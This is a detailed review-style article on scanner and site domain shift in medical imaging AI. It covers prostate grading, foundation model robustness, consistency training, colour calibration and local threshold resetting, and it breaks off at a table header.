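The difference matters when interpreting a study of biopsies from Erbil, Iraq. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) digitised 339 slides from 185 patients on a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a compact Grundium scanner. Many of the original slides were years old and some had faded, so the team cut fresh sections from the stored tissue, which largely removes the effect of slide ageing.

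They compared a task-specific model, trained from start to finish on prostate biopsies, with two models built on UNI and Virchow2. Those are foundation models, large networks pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images to turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features. The team left the foundation models unchanged and trained only the smaller network that turns their features into a grade. All three systems learned grading from the same Swedish and Norwegian slides. The figures here are quadratically weighted kappas for ISUP grade:

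| Model | Between scanners (average) | With the main pathologist | With the main pathologist, cancer slides only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 0.956 | 0.869 | 0.640 |
| UNI | 0.905 | 0.788 | 0.663 |
| Virchow2 | 0.929 | 0.848 | 0.619 |

The models' grades differed much less between scanners than they did from the pathologist's grades. Measured as one minus QWK, the task-specific model's disagreement between scanners was about a third of its disagreement with the pathologist (0.044 against 0.131). For the two foundation models, the proportion was a little under half.

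Across all slides, the most consistent model also agreed best with the pathologist. Among cancer slides alone, UNI agreed best with the pathologist despite being the least consistent, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Nearly half of the slides were benign, which makes a high QWK easier to reach. On the more detailed Gleason scale, agreement between scanners fell to 0.941 for the task-specific model, 0.872 for UNI and 0.899 for Virchow2.

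The comparison with pathologists used only the Hamamatsu images, so it does not show how accurate the models were on the other two scanners. The team also rescanned slides by hand when automatic focusing failed, which removed one source of scanner error. Muhammad Ali and colleagues describe the scanners as independent of the training data, but the protocol lists a Hamamatsu scanner of the same model, at the same institute, among those used to scan training slides. The description of the scanning gives no serial number, so readers cannot tell whether it was the same machine.

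### Breast cancer slides on five scanners

A model can also keep its AUC while its outputs for individual patients change. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from a single Stockholm hospital. They used a Philips scanner, two different Grundium models and two Hamamatsu machines of the same model. They compared 14 networks that turn images into features. Thirteen were trained on pathology images and one, a ResNet, on ordinary photographs.

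The team first compared features across scanners. For each slide scanned on one scanner, they found the scan from another scanner with the most similar features and checked whether it was of the same slide. Between the smaller Grundium and the Philips, the best network, CONCHv1.5, found the right slide 81.8% of the time and the worst, Phikon-v2, 25.8%. With Phikon-v2, a slide's Philips scan was usually more similar to a Grundium scan of another patient's slide than to the Grundium scan of the same slide.

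Every network was almost perfect between the two Hamamatsu machines. The Karolinska protocol counts a second machine of a familiar model as a new scanner, but this result suggests that, for slide scanners, such a machine may be a very mild test. One network, Virchow, did separate the two Hamamatsus slightly, so the difference is not always zero.

The researchers then trained small models on top of each network to predict three tumour markers (ER, PR and HER2) and the tumour's grade. They trained the models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested each one on all five scans of every Stockholm slide. AUC was broadly similar across scanners, except that grading was consistently somewhat worse on the smaller Grundium, which scans at half the magnification of the others.

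Agreement between scanners varied much more. The team measured it with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating the five scanners as raters of the same slides. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. If a model calls half of all slides positive, a kappa of 0.85 means that its answers for two randomly chosen scanners differ on 7.5% of slides, and a kappa of 0.4 means they differ on 30%.

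On most pairs of scanners, the same slides also got systematically higher probabilities on one than on the other, so sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold would differ between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues call this a loss of calibration, although they compared the probabilities with each other and not with how often the predictions came true. The conclusion still holds for most of the scanners, because if the average probability for the same group of patients differs between two scanners, it can match the true frequency on at most one of them.

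The ResNet, the study's example of a consistent but poor model, had a low AUC for HER2 but fairly high agreement between scanners. The researchers attributed this agreement to the model classifying nearly every slide as negative, since only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive. But kappa already subtracts the agreement that this would produce by chance. More likely, the ResNet classified much the same slides as positive on every scanner, and many of them were actually negative.

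All five scans came from a hospital that was not in the training data, and the study has no scores from the scanners that produced the training images. It therefore measures how much results vary among scanners, but not how much of a fall in accuracy is due to the scanner.

### Training a model to ignore the scanner

If the scanner changes a model's answers, developers can try to remove this sensitivity through training. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, built a dataset for measuring whether this works. They scanned 48 slides on each of five scanners, aligned the images and cut the same ten regions from all five scans of each slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images.

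Pairing images of the same region matters even before any model makes a prediction. When the team plotted the colours of all the images without regard to region, the five scanners largely overlapped, because tissue varies so much from region to region that it hides the scanner's contribution. Most of the scanners separated clearly once the team plotted each image's difference from the Leica AT2 image of the same region.

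Their model outlines cancer and the supporting tissue around it, so the consistency measure compares outlines. The Dice score is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If a model marks 100 pixels as cancer on one scan and 80 on another, and 72 of those pixels are marked on both, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 80%. The team calculates this score for all ten pairs of scanners and reports the average and the lowest score, because a hospital might own the worst pair.

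The training method, SimCons, shows the model each training image twice, once as it is and once with its colours or style altered. The model is penalised for wrong outlines and also for any difference between its two outlines:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The weight *λ* sets how much consistency counts. One way to alter the style is to change brightness and colour at random. Another, called FDA, swaps the broad patterns of colour and brightness between training images but keeps their fine structure.

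| Training | Average agreement | Worst pair | Accuracy on separate test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style changes | 84.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Random colour changes | 86.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Random colour changes and consistency penalty | 89.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| FDA | 88.1% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| FDA and consistency penalty | 90.3% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

Agreement for the worst pair rose by almost 10 points, and accuracy rose slightly. The training images came from only two of the five scanners, so the gain in agreement extends to scanners not used in training. But accuracy is the Dice score against hand-drawn outlines in another dataset, whose slides all came from those two training scanners. Ryu and colleagues therefore show that the model's outlines became more alike on the new scanners, but they did not directly measure whether the outlines became more correct there.

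A model can easily be consistent without being accurate. One that gave the same trivial outline for every image would have no consistency penalty. As the team raised *λ* above 0.3, agreement kept improving while accuracy fell.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, reached a similar result with real rescans instead of artificial style changes. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted mutations in the EGFR gene, which guide treatment. Their training method, ScanGen, makes the features of the same specimen more similar across scanners and those of different specimens on the same scanner less similar. On 224 test specimens, it reduced the variation between scanners by 8% to 69% for all five foundation models they tried. AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03.

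The measure of variation divides the standard deviation of the model's raw scores for each specimen across scanners by the absolute value of their mean. A standard deviation of 0.2 therefore counts as 0.1 when the mean is 2, but as 2 when the mean is 0.1. Undecided cases, whose scores are close to zero, dominate the average as a result, and a model could improve its result by moving scores away from zero without making them steadier. The rise in AUC makes it less likely that this alone explains the improvement.

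Training on three types of scanner reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The choice of scanners also mattered. The least useful combinations most often contained both Leica Aperio models, which suggests that developers gain more by adding a scanner from a different manufacturer than by adding a second model from the same one.

### Changing the manufacturer in radiology

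Researchers can rarely scan a patient again on a second machine, as they can a glass slide, so radiology studies usually compare different patients. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained one network on each manufacturer's images, tested both networks on both sets, and repeated the training and testing ten times from different random starting points.

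The average change in AUC on the other manufacturer's images was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. The individual datasets are less tidy:

| Images | Task | Change for each of the two networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Malignant lung nodules | −0.032, −0.048 | −0.040 |
| CT | Head and neck tumours | −0.018, −0.015 | −0.017 |
| CT | Virus status of throat cancers | +0.002, +0.013 | +0.008 |
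| CT | Kidney tumours | −0.056 (one network only) | −0.056 |
| MRI | Prostate tumours | −0.286, −0.035 | −0.161 |
| MRI | Breast cancer stage | −0.072, +0.005 | −0.034 |
| X-ray | Enlarged heart | −0.018, −0.116 | −0.067 |

Averaging the two directions cancels differences in difficulty between the two sets of images, but not other differences between the patients. The prostate scans, for example, came from three Dutch centres, so a change of manufacturer may also have meant a change of hospital.

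That dataset is also the main reason the average fall for MRI is so large. A network trained on Siemens prostate scans had an AUC of 0.791 on new Siemens scans and 0.505, no better than guessing, on scans from other manufacturers. Without that result, the average change for MRI is −0.034, a smaller fall than for X-ray, though the X-ray figure comes from a single dataset.

Guo and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the ranking. MRI operators can change several settings that alter the contrast between tissues, while CT settings are much more standardised. The small losses for CT fit that explanation, but two MRI datasets and one X-ray dataset are too few to establish the order. Adding random noise to the training images, a simple attempt to reduce the losses, did not help.

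### An eye scanner that broke the system

The loss was far larger in the best-known early case. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to decide how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina.

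The system uses one network to turn the scan into a map of 15 classes, such as layers of the retina, fluid and image artefacts, and a second network to recommend a referral from the map alone. On scans from the Topcon device used for training, the recommendation was wrong for 55 of 997 patients (5.5%). On scans from a Heidelberg device, it was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients, because the first network had mislabelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of the retina.

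The team then marked up 152 more scans from the Heidelberg device and retrained the mapping network on scans from both devices. They did not change the referral network. Errors on the same 116 patients fell to four, or 3.4%.

These patients were different from the 997, so comparing 5.5% with 46.6% does not isolate the effect of the device. Comparing results before and after the mapping network was trained to recognize tissue on the new device comes closer, because the patients, their scans and the correct referrals stayed the same and only the network changed. Nearly all of the loss must therefore have come from the appearance of the scans, not from harder cases or different labels.

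De Fauw and colleagues chose the Heidelberg device partly because its scans looked so different from the Topcon's. On 61 scans from a third manufacturer, Zeiss, the original system's error rate was 16.4%, and adding six marked-up Zeiss scans to the training data reduced it to 9.8%.

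## Do foundation models remove the gap?

Foundation models have not removed the gap. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) tested eleven foundation models. For all eleven, grading models trained on one hospital's biopsies agreed much less with the reference grades at a second hospital. Foundation models help when labelled slides are scarce, and developers can train a diagnostic model to ignore much of the scanner information in the foundation model's features.

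Foundation models are appealing because their pretraining needs no diagnoses. The DeepMind eye system regained its accuracy on a new device only after its developers had marked up scans from that device, which few hospitals could do for every product they install. A common pretraining method trains a network to produce similar features for two crops of the same image. Developers can therefore use any slides they can obtain, and one model, Virchow2, was trained on 3.1 million. A network trained on slides from many laboratories and scanners might learn features that barely change from one laboratory or scanner to another.

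Pretraining a network to match crops of the same image gives it no information about which differences between images are medical. Two crops of one image share a stain and scanner as well as tissue, so a feature that records the stain helps the network match them. Varying the colours during pretraining discourages such features but may not eliminate them.

### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly a foundation model's features reflect the medical centre. They took 2,000 image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five types of cancer and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and counted how many came from the same type of cancer and how many from the same centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

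$$R_k = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_n}{m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_n}$$

Here *n* is the number of patches and *k* is the number of neighbours, which is 50 in this study. For patch *i*, *b*ᵢ is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type and *m*ᵢ is the number from the same centre.

Suppose that 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre, and 10 share neither. The index for that patch is 25/35, or 0.71. Neighbours that share both are included in both totals, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Among neighbours that share only one, three times as many share the centre as the cancer type, so the index can be 0.71 despite a large imbalance.

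Virchow2 had an index of 1.2 and was the only one of the ten models above 1. Its predecessor Virchow had 0.93. For four other models, the index can be set beside the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the features to identify the cancer type or the centre:

| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type identified | Centre identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
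| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

The two models with the lowest indices identified cancer types best. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of this accuracy came from recognising which centre an image came from and would disappear at a new hospital. Phikon also had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

The team also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. All five centres had supplied breast and colon cancer data, so if the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours for these cancers would have come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Phikon-v2 was also the least consistent model in several comparisons in the five-scanner breast cancer study.

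The index is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, and de Jong and colleagues also recommend judging foundation models by both. Features made of random numbers would be useless for diagnosis but would have an index of about 1.0, higher than nine of the ten models. This is because, judging by the make-up of the dataset, a randomly chosen patch shares its cancer type with 21% of the patches on average, and its centre with 21% too.

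### Larger and smaller benchmarks

PathoROB extended the index to three collections of slides: CAMELYON, The Cancer Genome Atlas and a set of oesophageal cancers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarises its results for 20 foundation models. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), but this leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Standardising the stain colours and then statistically removing differences between centres from the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

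Developers have begun to design models with the PathoROB benchmark in mind. *HERO* (Kong, Radovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on 500 million image tiles from about 575,000 slides and compares it with others on the benchmark. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* instead fine-tunes ten existing models.

PANDA-PLUS-Bench is much smaller. Ebbert and Della Corte chose nine prostate slides on which annotators had outlined benign tissue and Gleason patterns 3 and 4 in detail, and divided the slides into 2,770 patches. They ran three tests on seven foundation models. In the within-slide test, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier learned from 80% of the patches on a slide and labelled the rest. In the cross-slide test, it learned from eight slides and labelled the ninth. The third test measured how often the models' features revealed which slide a patch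 came from, where guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy within a slide | Accuracy across slides | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 84.6% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 84.6% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 81.0% |

The cross-slide accuracies are worse than they look because the published patch counts imply that always answering "pattern 4", the most common label, would be correct for an average of 46% of the patches on each slide. Virchow2, the best model on the original robustness index, scored barely above that.

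Besides features that identify the slide, label frequencies could also contribute to the difference between the two tests, because a classifier trained on part of a slide learns which patterns are common there. Always giving each slide's most common label, without looking at any tissue, would be right 55% of the time, 9 percentage points better than always answering "pattern 4".

All nine slides came from Radboud, so the benchmark does not directly test how models perform on a new laboratory or scanner. It does show that a stronger slide signature in a model's features does not always do more harm. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had the features that revealed the slide most clearly, but it also had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar slides.

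### Training at Radboud and testing at Karolinska

Gustafsson and Rantalainen measured the effect on grading itself, using the public PANDA slides from Radboud and Karolinska. They kept each foundation model's parameters fixed and trained a small network to predict ISUP grade from its features. With UNI's features, QWK was 0.888 when training and testing both included slides from the two hospitals. Scores were similar when they trained and tested on slides from just one hospital. But when they trained on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides, QWK was 0.247, with a standard deviation of 0.138 across ten training runs.

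The Karolinska slides included more low grades, which could lower QWK by itself. Gustafsson and Rantalainen therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of every grade at both hospitals. The fall in QWK was slightly smaller but still large. Changing the mix of grades within Radboud also had only a modest effect, so the grade mix cannot explain most of the fall. They attribute it to the appearance of the images. The hospitals used different laboratories and different scanners, 3DHISTECH at Radboud and Leica and Hamamatsu at Karolinska. Different grading habits could also have contributed, and this design cannot separate their effect from that of the images.

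Newer or larger foundation models did not reliably remove the gap. UNI2-h, H-optimus-1 and Virchow2 were trained on at least twice as many slides as their previous versions, but the gains at Karolinska were small and inconsistent. H0-mini, a compact model designed for robustness, had no clear advantage over the model it was derived from. However, CONCHv1.5 was among the best models at Karolinska, while the original CONCH was among the worst in several tests.

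Adding Radboud training slides raised the score at Radboud but not at Karolinska. Replacing a small share of them with Karolinska slides brought agreement close to that of a model trained entirely on Karolinska slides. The team kept the training set at 4,000 slides and tried several mixtures, starting with 1% (40 slides) from Karolinska. Once the training set includes Karolinska slides, Karolinska is no longer an external hospital. The public data do not include patient identifiers, so slides from the same man could be in both the training and test sets. This overlap could also have inflated the 0.888.

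The 0.247 is probably near the worst case for a carefully developed product. The team left out stain normalisation and random colour changes to preserve the difference between the hospitals, and trained each model to grade using slides from only one of them. In the PANDA competition, where teams could train on slides from both hospitals, the average QWK of the selected algorithms fell only from 0.931 to 0.862 in the American external cohort and 0.868 in the European one. The PANDA figures come from different test slides and cover only the best algorithms, but the contrast suggests that variety in the labelled slides matters even when a foundation model has already been trained on slides from many hospitals.

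### Two foundation models against one trained for the task

The Karolinska group had far more labelled slides. In their 2025 study, Mulliqi and colleagues used over 100,000 prostate biopsies from 7,342 patients, collected at 15 sites in 11 countries. They compared the task-specific model with the two built on frozen versions of UNI and Virchow2, the same three models later tested on the Iraqi biopsies. All three combined patches into a grade for the whole slide in the same way, so they differed in the network that turns patches into features.

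The foundation models performed better when there were few labelled slides. A frozen network already supplies useful features, so the small network on top has relatively little to learn. A fully trained model has to learn its features from the same few slides and can easily overfit to them. With enough labelled slides, the three models reached similar agreement with pathologists on both internal and external slides, and the task-specific model was sometimes ahead.

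Extensive training on prostate slides also reduced clinically serious grading errors, mistakes on difficult types of tissue, and variation between scanners. Muhammad Ali and colleagues counted an error as serious if a model called a benign slide grade 2 or higher, or called a slide of grade 2 or higher benign. On the Iraqi biopsies, the task-specific model made such errors on 5 of 337 slides, Virchow2 on 7 and UNI on 16.

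The foundation models also used up to 35 times as much energy, which adds to the cost of running them on every biopsy.

These results do not show that pretraining is harmful, because the study compared frozen networks with a fully trained one. Gustafsson and Rantalainen note that the ranking of foundation models could change if developers also adjusted them to the task. Image resolution may also have affected the results, because all three models received patches at 1.0 µm per pixel and only the task-specific network could adapt its features to that scale.

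Full training does not remove the gap either. In the study of biopsies that needed an extra stain, a model from this project correctly classified 93% of benign slides in Stavanger but 83% in Switzerland at the same threshold.

### Slides up to two decades old

Ji and colleagues had planned a test on ProMort, an archive of Swedish biopsies from 1998 to 2015. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* later reported the results of that test for all three models, using 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 patients in 14 regions. It calls the task-specific model GleasonAI.

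The study also helps to settle which hospitals supplied the training data, since it lists only the S:t Göran, Stavanger and Stockholm3 cohorts and not Radboud. The 3DHISTECH scanner that digitised the archive therefore came from a manufacturer whose scanners were not used for the training data, although the developers had some experience with that make from the Radboud tuning slides. The number of training slides is less certain, because the ProMort study gives 61,483 and Muhammad Ali and colleagues give 51,247 for the same models.

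GleasonAI's QWK against the main pathologist was 0.86 in both parts of the archive. Among cancers alone, it was 0.71 in one part and 0.68 in the other, because benign cores no longer raised the score. In a smaller set of 548 cancers on which two pathologists had disagreed, the model's average QWK with the pathologists was 0.62, and the pathologists' QWK with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. In another small set of 347 randomly chosen cores, the model's QWK was 0.90 and the pathologists' ranged from 0.90 to 0.94.

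The age of the slides made little difference to GleasonAI's performance. With a similar mix of grades in each period, QWK was 0.83 for biopsies from 1998–2001 and 0.87 for those from 2012–2015, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Regional differences could have hidden an effect of age, so the team repeated the analysis on slides from Malmö alone and found QWKs of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 in three successive periods.

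UNI and Virchow2 did about as well as GleasonAI on recent biopsies, but their agreement declined progressively on older ones. Xiaoyi Ji and the other researchers suggest that training GleasonAI's whole network on prostate slides may have made its features less sensitive to fading and old preparation methods. The evidence for this is limited because the comparison was exploratory and the Malmö check covered only GleasonAI, so regional differences may have contributed to the foundation models' decline. The researchers also excluded slides of inadequate quality, which could make all three models look less affected by slide age than they are.

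The foundation models generally detected more of the cancers than GleasonAI but raised more false alarms. GleasonAI had the best agreement on Gleason scores in four of five regions in one part of the archive and seven of 14 in the other. A foundation model had the best agreement in the other eight.

The people who built the task-specific model also had a large part in testing it. Nita Mulliqi, Kimmo Kartasalo and Martin Eklund co-wrote both the 2025 comparison and the ProMort study, which lists their shares in Clinsight AB as a competing interest. A published protocol limited how far they could adjust the main analyses after seeing the results, but it gives less protection to an exploratory comparison, where the researchers also decide how much effort to put into each competing model. A group with no stake in any of the models could settle the matter by repeating the comparison with fully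 trained versions of UNI and Virchow2.

### The case for foundation models

Prostate cancer grading suits a specialised model unusually well, because hospitals have graded so many biopsies. For a rare cancer or a newly discovered mutation, there may be only a few hundred labelled slides, and training a whole network on them would be risky. One foundation model can be used for many such tasks, with only a small network to train for each.

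In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 foundation models predicted molecular markers, tissue properties and patient outcomes. The 13 cohorts included 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. CONCH did best overall, with Virchow2 close behind. Combining their predictions beat each individual model on 55% of the tasks, which suggests that different pretraining data produce complementary features.

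The team concluded that the diversity of pretraining data mattered more than the amount. CONCH fits this conclusion, since its developers used 1.1 million captioned images and about 21,000 slides, far fewer than the 3.1 million slides used for Virchow2. But CONCH did poorly when Gustafsson and Rantalainen moved it from Radboud to Karolinska, so a high average across many tasks does not guarantee good performance between a particular pair of hospitals.

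The benchmark compared foundation models only with each other, not with models trained fully for each task. It is good evidence for choosing between foundation models, but it cannot contradict the Karolinska group's result. Gustafsson and Rantalainen also tested an older alternative, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Within the same hospitals, every pathology foundation model clearly outperformed it.

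### When does a site signature do harm?

A diagnostic model does not have to use all the information in its features. Suppose a foundation model supplies two features. Feature 1 rises with abnormal nuclei and with a darker stain, while feature 2 rises only with a darker stain. A benign slide has a true abnormality of 0.30, and the threshold for cancer is 0.50. Hospital B stains more darkly than hospital A, which adds 0.30 to both features. Hospital C's scanner sharpens the image, which adds 0.30 to feature 1 only.

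| Hospital | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score from feature 1 alone | Score from feature 1 minus feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30, benign | 0.30, benign |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60, false alarm | 0.30, benign |
| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60, false alarm | 0.60, false alarm |

Feature 2 identifies hospital B perfectly and has no medical meaning, but it lets the model correct for the darker stain. Deleting it would make the features look more robust but would make the diagnoses worse.

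A model trained only at hospital A would not learn this correction, because feature 2 is always zero there. Adding a few slides from hospital B would be enough for the model to learn it, which may be why a small share of Karolinska slides helped so much. But the correction does not work at hospital C, where the images differ in a way that the training slides did not. The signature also does harm if most of hospital B's training slides show cancer, because feature 2 then predicts the label and the model can learn to use it as a shortcut.

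Neighbour-based measures such as the robustness index cannot distinguish these cases. They compare all the features together, whereas a trained network can give some of them little or no weight.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, used eight foundation models to predict survival in colorectal cancer. For most of the test patients, a British laboratory had stained and scanned one section of the tumour, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained another and scanned it on five scanners. A simple classifier, trained on different patients, used the models' features to identify which of the five scanners had produced an image, and was correct at least 98.6% of the time.

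With ordinary training, information about the scanner affected the predictions. Two images from the same patient led to the same good-or-poor prognosis about 80% of the time with features from Hibou-L, 86% with Phikon-v2, and 90% to 93% with the other six foundation models. The team then retrained the small prediction networks with two added penalties, one for different internal features when the same piece of tissue was scanned on different scanners, and one for different final scores for the same slide. The foundation models did not change, so the scanner was as easy to identify from their features as before.

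Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight foundation models, and the accuracy of survival predictions stayed the same or improved. The training method mattered more than the choice of foundation model. Even the least consistent model, when trained with the penalties, gave steadier scores than the most consistent model trained without them.

In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, accuracy improved as well. With Virchow2's features, agreement between images rose from 83% to 97% and AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. As in the SCORPION experiments, very strong penalties further improved consistency but reduced accuracy. The best penalty strength differed widely between foundation models and between the two tasks, so developers need tuning data to find it.

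The method also requires scans of the same slides from at least two machines, which most hospitals do not have. The team also chose its settings using slides scanned on the same five Norwegian scanners. The results are strong evidence that a model can learn to ignore differences between known scanners, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a scanner its developers have never tried.

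## What should a hospital check before relying on a published accuracy?

A hospital should check whether the published test used the same scanner model, scanner software and threshold as the hospital does, and then run the product on its own recent cases. If accuracy is lower on those cases, the hospital can make its images look more like the training images or adapt the model to its own images. The simplest way to adapt the model is to move the threshold.

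Comparing the hospital with the published study costs little. Staff can look for these details in the paper or ask the vendor:

- Which scanner models, settings and software versions produced the test images, and did any of them also produce training images?
- Did the researchers fix the threshold before the test, and is it the one the hospital will receive? With its threshold fixed, the cribriform model lost nearly half of its specificity in Japan.
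- Did anyone adjust the model to the test hospital first? If so, the hospital needs the same adjustment.
- What were the sensitivity and specificity at each hospital, as well as the pooled figures?
- Which cases did the researchers exclude, such as blurred slides or very small samples?

### Correcting a scanner's colours

Colour calibration brings the colours in the site's images closer to a common standard. A technician scans a glass slide carrying patches of known colour, and software compares the colours the scanner recorded with the true ones. The software then builds a colour profile for that scanner and uses it to convert every later image to standard colours.

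Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, tested colour calibration on prostate biopsies with a commercial slide called Sierra. The slide has patches of stained biological material, whose colours the maker measures with a laboratory instrument. The team trained a grading model on 3,651 Stockholm3 slides from a single Aperio scanner and tested it on slides from three other hospitals, each with a different Hamamatsu scanner. They then repeated the training and testing with calibrated images. They did the same for a model built on the foundation model UNI.

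The figures are linearly weighted kappas for ISUP grade, which penalise an error in proportion to the number of grades it is off by. They are not comparable with quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), which uses the square of that number.

| Test slides | Trained for the task, original colours | Trained for the task, calibrated | UNI, original colours | UNI, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska (229) | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
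| Stavanger (860) | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.547 | 0.670 |
| Aarhus (72) | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.424 | 0.459 |

Calibration helped the task-specific model a great deal at two hospitals but made little difference at the third. UNI needed it less, and its improvement was statistically significant only at Stavanger.

At Stavanger, the published rates imply that the task-specific model missed 121 of 251 cancer slides without calibration and 24 with it, while false alarms rose from 2 to 25 among 609 benign slides. The AUC was 0.982 without calibration and 0.976 with it, so the model already ranked the uncalibrated slides very well, but its threshold was too high. A lower threshold would probably have caught most of the missed cancers without any change to the images. For Karolinska, the paper's text and table give the sensitivity and specificity before and after calibration in opposite order, so only the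 kappa and AUC are usable.

The gains may be larger than a hospital would see with a current product. This model was trained on images from one scanner, whereas developers now often use several. The team also chose the thresholds using other slides from Karolinska, where the improvement was largest. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Sierra. But the calibration slide and the Karolinska biopsies were scanned more than a year apart, and a profile made closer to the time of the biopsy scans might have worked better.

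A hospital can't expect the same result just from buying a calibration slide, because the team also retrained the model on calibrated images. A product trained on uncorrected images could do worse on corrected ones. Using the Aperio scanner's built-in colour profile instead of the slide gave worse results than leaving the images uncorrected.

### Stain normalisation in software

Calibrating the scanner can correct only for differences between scanners. Stain normalisation tries to correct for differences in staining as well, by altering each image to match a reference. Ji and colleagues compared the calibration slide with two stain normalisation methods. The Macenko method estimates the colours of the two dyes on a slide and replaces them with reference colours. The other method, a cycle-GAN, is a neural network that learns to convert one hospital's images to the style of another's.

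| Test slides | No correction | Calibration slide | Macenko | Cycle-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Stavanger | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |
| Aarhus | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |

The Macenko method nearly doubled kappa at Karolinska but made the model much worse at Stavanger, where sensitivity fell from 52% to 38%. The cycle-GAN matched the calibration slide at Stavanger but did worse than no correction at Aarhus. The team had to train a separate cycle-GAN for each hospital, with 368 slides at Stavanger and only 30 at Aarhus, which may explain the difference.

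Restyling networks can also accidentally alter the shapes of the tissue, which is a serious fault when a model will use the image to judge the shapes of glands. If the laboratory changes its stain, someone has to retrain the network and test the whole system again. The restyling network of Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues restored almost all of the lost AUC on two small sets. But a hospital would need labelled local slides to check that the approach works there, and it could use those slides to reset the threshold instead.

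### Resetting the threshold on local cases

To reset a threshold, the hospital runs the unchanged model on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses and sorts them by score. It picks the threshold that gives the sensitivity or specificity it wants, then measures both on a second set of local cases, because measuring them on the first set would overstate how well the threshold performs.

The number of cases needed for the second set depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected rate *p* and a 95% interval extending *h* on either side, it is roughly

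$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{h^2}$$

A hospital needs 73 cancer cases to measure a sensitivity of about 95% to within 5 percentage points, and 139 benign cases to measure a specificity of about 90% with the same precision. A laboratory where 40% of prostate slides show cancer would get both from about 232 consecutive slides, or somewhat more if many come from the same patients. A breast screening service that finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women would need to screen more than 9,000 women to collect 73 cancers.

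Choosing the threshold also takes many cases. If a hospital sets it to catch 95 of 100 local cancers, the true sensitivity could be between about 90% and 98%.

Breast screening has the best recent evidence on local thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites, which used three types of machine. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. The team compared one threshold for every machine, 23, with a separate threshold for each:

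| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
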